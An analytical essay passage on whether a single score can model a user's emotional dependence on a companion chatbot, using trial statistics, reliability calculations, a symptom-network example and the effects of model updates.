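Messages could fill the gap between questionnaires if they were informative enough. Suppose a classifier gives a noisy reading of Nora's need from each message, with an error variance of 5. If the errors were independent, 77 readings would have a combined error variance of 0.065, almost as good as the questionnaire's 0.053. But if Nora writes effusively to everybody, all her readings will err in the same direction. A shared error with a variance of 0.20 would raise the total to 0.265 and reduce the weight of the messages to 0.27. In the trial, early dependence scores showed no clear relationship with affective cues, so real messages may be even less useful.

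Chen et al. avoided the problem when they collected data for their model by asking people four questions about trust after every object. In the later experiments, the robot estimated trust from its model alone, without using the questionnaire answers. Asking after every object was practical with five objects, but few people would answer four questions after every message to a chatbot. Weekly estimates may be frequent enough for deciding whether to offer Nora help, because dependence scores changed little from week to week in the trial, but they are much too infrequent for choosing the chatbot's next sentence.

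### Whether the score tracks one quantity

People who score high on one item in a dependence or attachment scale usually score high on the others, which is the main argument for treating the total as one quantity. But in the inventory by Chen and colleagues, four groups of items fitted the data better than one. The nurse and the widower also have the same total, though they would react very differently to a shutdown, so the total is not a state variable for predicting that reaction.

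Measures of attachment can also change in opposite directions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, separation distress rose while perceived understanding fell. Even if the rise reflects only the final week, both changes would be hard to model with a single attachment variable. A model could instead use two variables or predict only separation distress.

Trust has the same difficulty. Chen et al. acknowledge that several numbers might describe trust more accurately than one. Even a correct trust score may not determine what somebody does. *ToP-ToM* compares two models of people with low trust in a robot: in one they ignore its advice, and in the other they do the opposite. A chatbot that treated both kinds of people alike would badly misjudge how its advice affected one kind.

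### Whether the chatbot's actions move it

Random assignment provides good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, at least on average. Its effect on loneliness over a month is close to zero, so b in the state equation for loneliness would be too. Loneliness may still help predict who turns to a chatbot, but a model that chose replies to change loneliness would have almost no effect on it.

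The state equation also assumes that an action adds the same amount to everyone's need. However, the March 2025 version of the trial paper reports that people with high dependence after the first week ended lower if they had the engaging voice than if they typed, by 0.13 points for each point of initial dependence. If that were correct, the voice would change the carry-over, a, as well as adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The later revision reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so the earlier result is more useful as an example of how the assumption could fail than as evidence about voice.

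People also get used to a chatbot. In Kirk's trial, the groups with warm and distant chatbots were alike on average before the first session, so if a is between 0 and 1, the model predicts a gap of b after one session and b + ab after two, and the gap can only grow or level off. But for ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, the gap shrank, because ratings of warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session and those of distant ones rose by 0.19.

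A model that starts from the first rating can fit the data, but only because it leaves out how people formed their first impression. One could argue for starting there because nobody has an opinion of a chatbot before trying it. To include how the first impression formed, the model needs a second quantity, such as how new the chatbot still feels to the user.

Other inputs can affect a person's state as much as the chatbot's actions do. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) models changes in a person's trust as depending on incidents along the way, whether the person takes over, and how well the robot handles the incidents. The designers can list the possible incidents in advance. Nobody can do this for Nora, whose need for the chatbot may depend on a phone call from her sister that the chatbot has no record of.

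### Whether the present value summarises the past

The trial's loneliness scores offer a simple test. If each score depended only on the one before, the four-week carry-over of 0.88 in the March version would shrink over the 13 such periods in a year to:

0.88¹³ ≈ 0.19

The one-year correlations among adolescents were far higher, at 0.47 to 0.71, and adults' loneliness is generally even more stable. Today's loneliness score clearly doesn't contain all the information in earlier scores that could help predict next year's.

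However, the scores measure the hidden state with error. This error lowers the correlation between any two surveys by the same factor, however far apart they are, whereas fading of the state lowers it further every month. If the reliability is 0.90, the carry-over of hidden loneliness over four weeks is 0.88/0.90 = 0.978. After a year, the correlation between scores would be 0.90 × 0.978¹³, or about 0.67, which is within the observed range.

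| Four-week carry-over of the score | Assumed reliability | Predicted correlation after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

If the trial's regression overstated the carry-over by only 0.03, the prediction would fall from 0.67 to 0.43. Most published reliabilities for the loneliness scale are below 0.88, and a reliability that low would imply that hidden loneliness had a carry-over above 1. People probably repeat some of their errors from one survey to the next, so neither the carry-over nor the reliability is exact enough for a strict test.

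Adding an earlier score to the regression doesn't solve the problem. Suppose history doesn't matter and the reliability is 0.90. If researchers predict a third score from the previous two, the most recent gets a weight of 0.54 and the earlier one still gets 0.38. The earlier score helps because it is another noisy reading of the same state, so researchers would be wrong to conclude from its weight that the past has a direct effect.

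A fixed trait combined with a fading state can produce the same figures. In the mixture considered earlier, the correlation after a year is 0.68. The two explanations give clearly different predictions only over longer intervals. After five years, a fading state alone predicts a correlation of 0.21 between scores, while the mixture predicts 0.60.

The difference matters for individuals. Suppose Nora and Tom both have a true loneliness of 2.50 today, but Nora's usual level is 2.00 and Tom's is 3.00. In the mixture, about a quarter of a temporary departure remains after a year, so Nora should fall to about 2.13 and Tom should rise to about 2.87. Their past scores help predict these different changes, which can't be predicted from their present loneliness alone because it is the same for both.

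The trial allows a more direct check for dependence. In the March version, among people with the same first dependence score, those with experience of companion chatbots scored 0.12 points higher on average at the end. If the score's reliability is 0.90, measurement error could explain this difference only if the experienced users had started about 1.4 points more dependent than the others, which is nearly two standard deviations. If the reliability is 0.80, a starting difference of about 0.6 points would be enough.

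Measurement error alone is therefore an unlikely explanation unless the scale is fairly unreliable, so the past probably contains some information that the first score misses. But some of these people may have kept using a companion app during the study, in which case the model would be missing a present influence rather than an effect of the past. The March regression may also have made the association look more certain than it was.

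*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support from AI is path-dependent, because people who find it better than expected come back for more. This is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a state variable. Good early conversations could raise Nora's need, and her current need could then fully explain why she returns. The paper presents the 981-person trial as the most direct evidence for its argument and concludes that a month of routine conversation was enough to redirect people's preferences for support. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that the conversations caused any change.

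Chen et al.'s robot study offers a better example of history mattering. They found that a success raised trust more when it came early than when it came late, although they assume that trust is a compact summary of everything that has happened between robot and partner. If this effect depends on the order of events and not just on how much people already trust the robot, then current trust alone isn't enough to predict the next value of trust.

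Their statistical support for trust is also modest. A model in which people's choices depended on trust fitted the data slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), but it had at least three more parameters. By a common rule of thumb, each extra parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least 1, so a gain of 3.03 barely justifies them. The comparison shows at most that including trust improves the model, not that the rest of the history can be ignored once trust is known.

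An experiment could test whether people's present need for a chatbot is enough to predict their later need. Researchers could give half the participants a warm chatbot for two weeks and then a distant one, give the other half the same chatbots in the opposite order, and then move everyone to the same chatbot. If people who reported the same need at that point later differed depending on the order they had been assigned, their present need would not be enough to predict their later need. Giving several questionnaires close together at that point would reduce the error in their starting scores.

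### Adding to the state, or only predicting

If one number isn't enough to describe a user's state, researchers can add others. The state can include both a user's usual loneliness and her current departure from it, just as a chess program's state includes whether the king has moved. Luo and colleagues similarly store facts from past conversations separately from the user's present condition and retrieve both before each reply.

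Carroll and colleagues prove, in the paper with Bob's example, that a system can in principle pursue any goal that depends on the whole course of an interaction if the state includes everything that has happened so far. But after four weeks, such a state would contain about 300 messages. No two users would share it, so what happened to Tom could not help predict what will happen to Nora.

Even a few variables produce many possible states. If researchers describe each user by need, trust, loneliness, time since first use and contact with family, each as low, medium or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible states, or about four people per state in a trial of 981. Researchers can reduce the number by assuming that the quantities act separately, but then the model depends largely on that assumption where it should depend on data.

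A more modest approach is to use the score only for prediction. A company could check whether people with high separation anxiety scores tend to be distressed after a shutdown and, if so, offer them help before the next one. This would work even if the score didn't fully summarize the past or even track a single quantity, as long as the predictions were good.

With this approach, a prediction learned under one chatbot may fail under another. Suppose that people who score above 2.5 on dependence usually stop seeing friends within a year. If the company then trains its chatbot to encourage visits to friends, the old rule will give too many warnings. If it trains the chatbot to lower users' scores, they may learn to describe their need in milder terms while seeing their friends no more than before. A company choosing between chatbots needs to know what effects each would have, and a good predictor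 doesn't provide that.

### Symptoms that cause one another

Adding quantities to the state still treats need as something real behind the answers. The network view, which psychologists have applied mainly to mental disorders such as depression, doesn't require this, because symptoms in a network affect one another directly. Nora might confide in the chatbot at night, come to miss it during the day, and then start checking it at work. "Dependence" would be a name for this whole pattern instead of its cause.

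In the invented example below, each symptom keeps half its strength from one week to the next. Confiding also passes 0.4 of its strength to missing the chatbot, and missing it passes the same share to checking at work.

| | Confiding | Missing it | Checking at work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, this week | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Nora, next week | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Tom, this week | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
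| Tom, next week | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Nora and Tom start with the same total, but hers barely falls while his halves. The total is not a state variable in this example, although the three symptoms together are. A network can therefore be modeled with state variables, but not with a single score.

The two views also imply different ways to help Nora. If one underlying need causes all three symptoms, persuading her not to open the chatbot at work would not change that need. If the symptoms instead reinforce one another, as in the network view, stopping the late-night confiding would gradually weaken the other two, even if nobody addressed them.

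Qualitative evidence fits the network view fairly well. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), participants expressed dependence after disclosing their problems to an AI companion and receiving support. One man came to rely on a character called Psychologist for guidance after several conversations about a girl he liked. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI because it seemed to mean they had no one else. Confiding, dependence and sadness could plausibly reinforce one another in these cases.

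But loneliness could cause all three. The study found emotional dependence alongside relational harm 25 times, and this count can't show which came first. Some symptoms are also too similar to cause each other. A person who says that she needs the chatbot and that she would miss it may be saying the same thing twice, and this could appear in a network analysis as a strong causal link.

Daily questions about each symptom would help establish the order, although repeated questions might affect the answers. Changing one symptom and watching the others would be more convincing. For example, researchers could ask some users to stop chatting after 10 p.m. and see whether they later missed the chatbot less during the day.

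### When the company updates the model

All these models assume that a and b stay the same long enough to estimate them. Chen et al. list a similar assumption as a limitation of their work, since their robot's abilities never change. But chatbots change often. Across the 100 AI models that Kirk and colleagues compared, relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. A model of users fitted to the chatbots of 2023 would therefore describe people's reactions to products that were noticeably less relationship-seeking than those of 2025.

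If an update makes the chatbot better at comforting people, the same kind of reply may have a larger effect, which changes b. If the new version forgets earlier conversations, a user's need may fade faster, which changes a. The update itself can also upset people, as it did many users of Replika and GPT-4o. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) concludes from users' posts that decisions about memory and personality have direct psychological consequences.

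The observation equation may change at the same time, because news of an update can shift people's answers without changing their need. A rise in scores that week could then reflect a change in either equation.

With enough users, researchers could at least tell that something had changed. If an update raised everyone's score by 0.10 points in a week, and individual scores normally varied by about 0.41 points between two weeks, researchers could usually detect the change using scores from about 135 people. They couldn't detect it from Nora's scores alone. Her filter would keep using the old values of a and b, so its forecasts would get worse while its calculated uncertainty stayed the same.

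A company could estimate the new values by randomly assigning some users to keep the old version for a few weeks and comparing their scores with everyone else's. The comparison would be fair only if people kept using the version they were given. Given the protests over GPT-4o, many users assigned to a new model might well switch to another chatbot before the first questionnaire.
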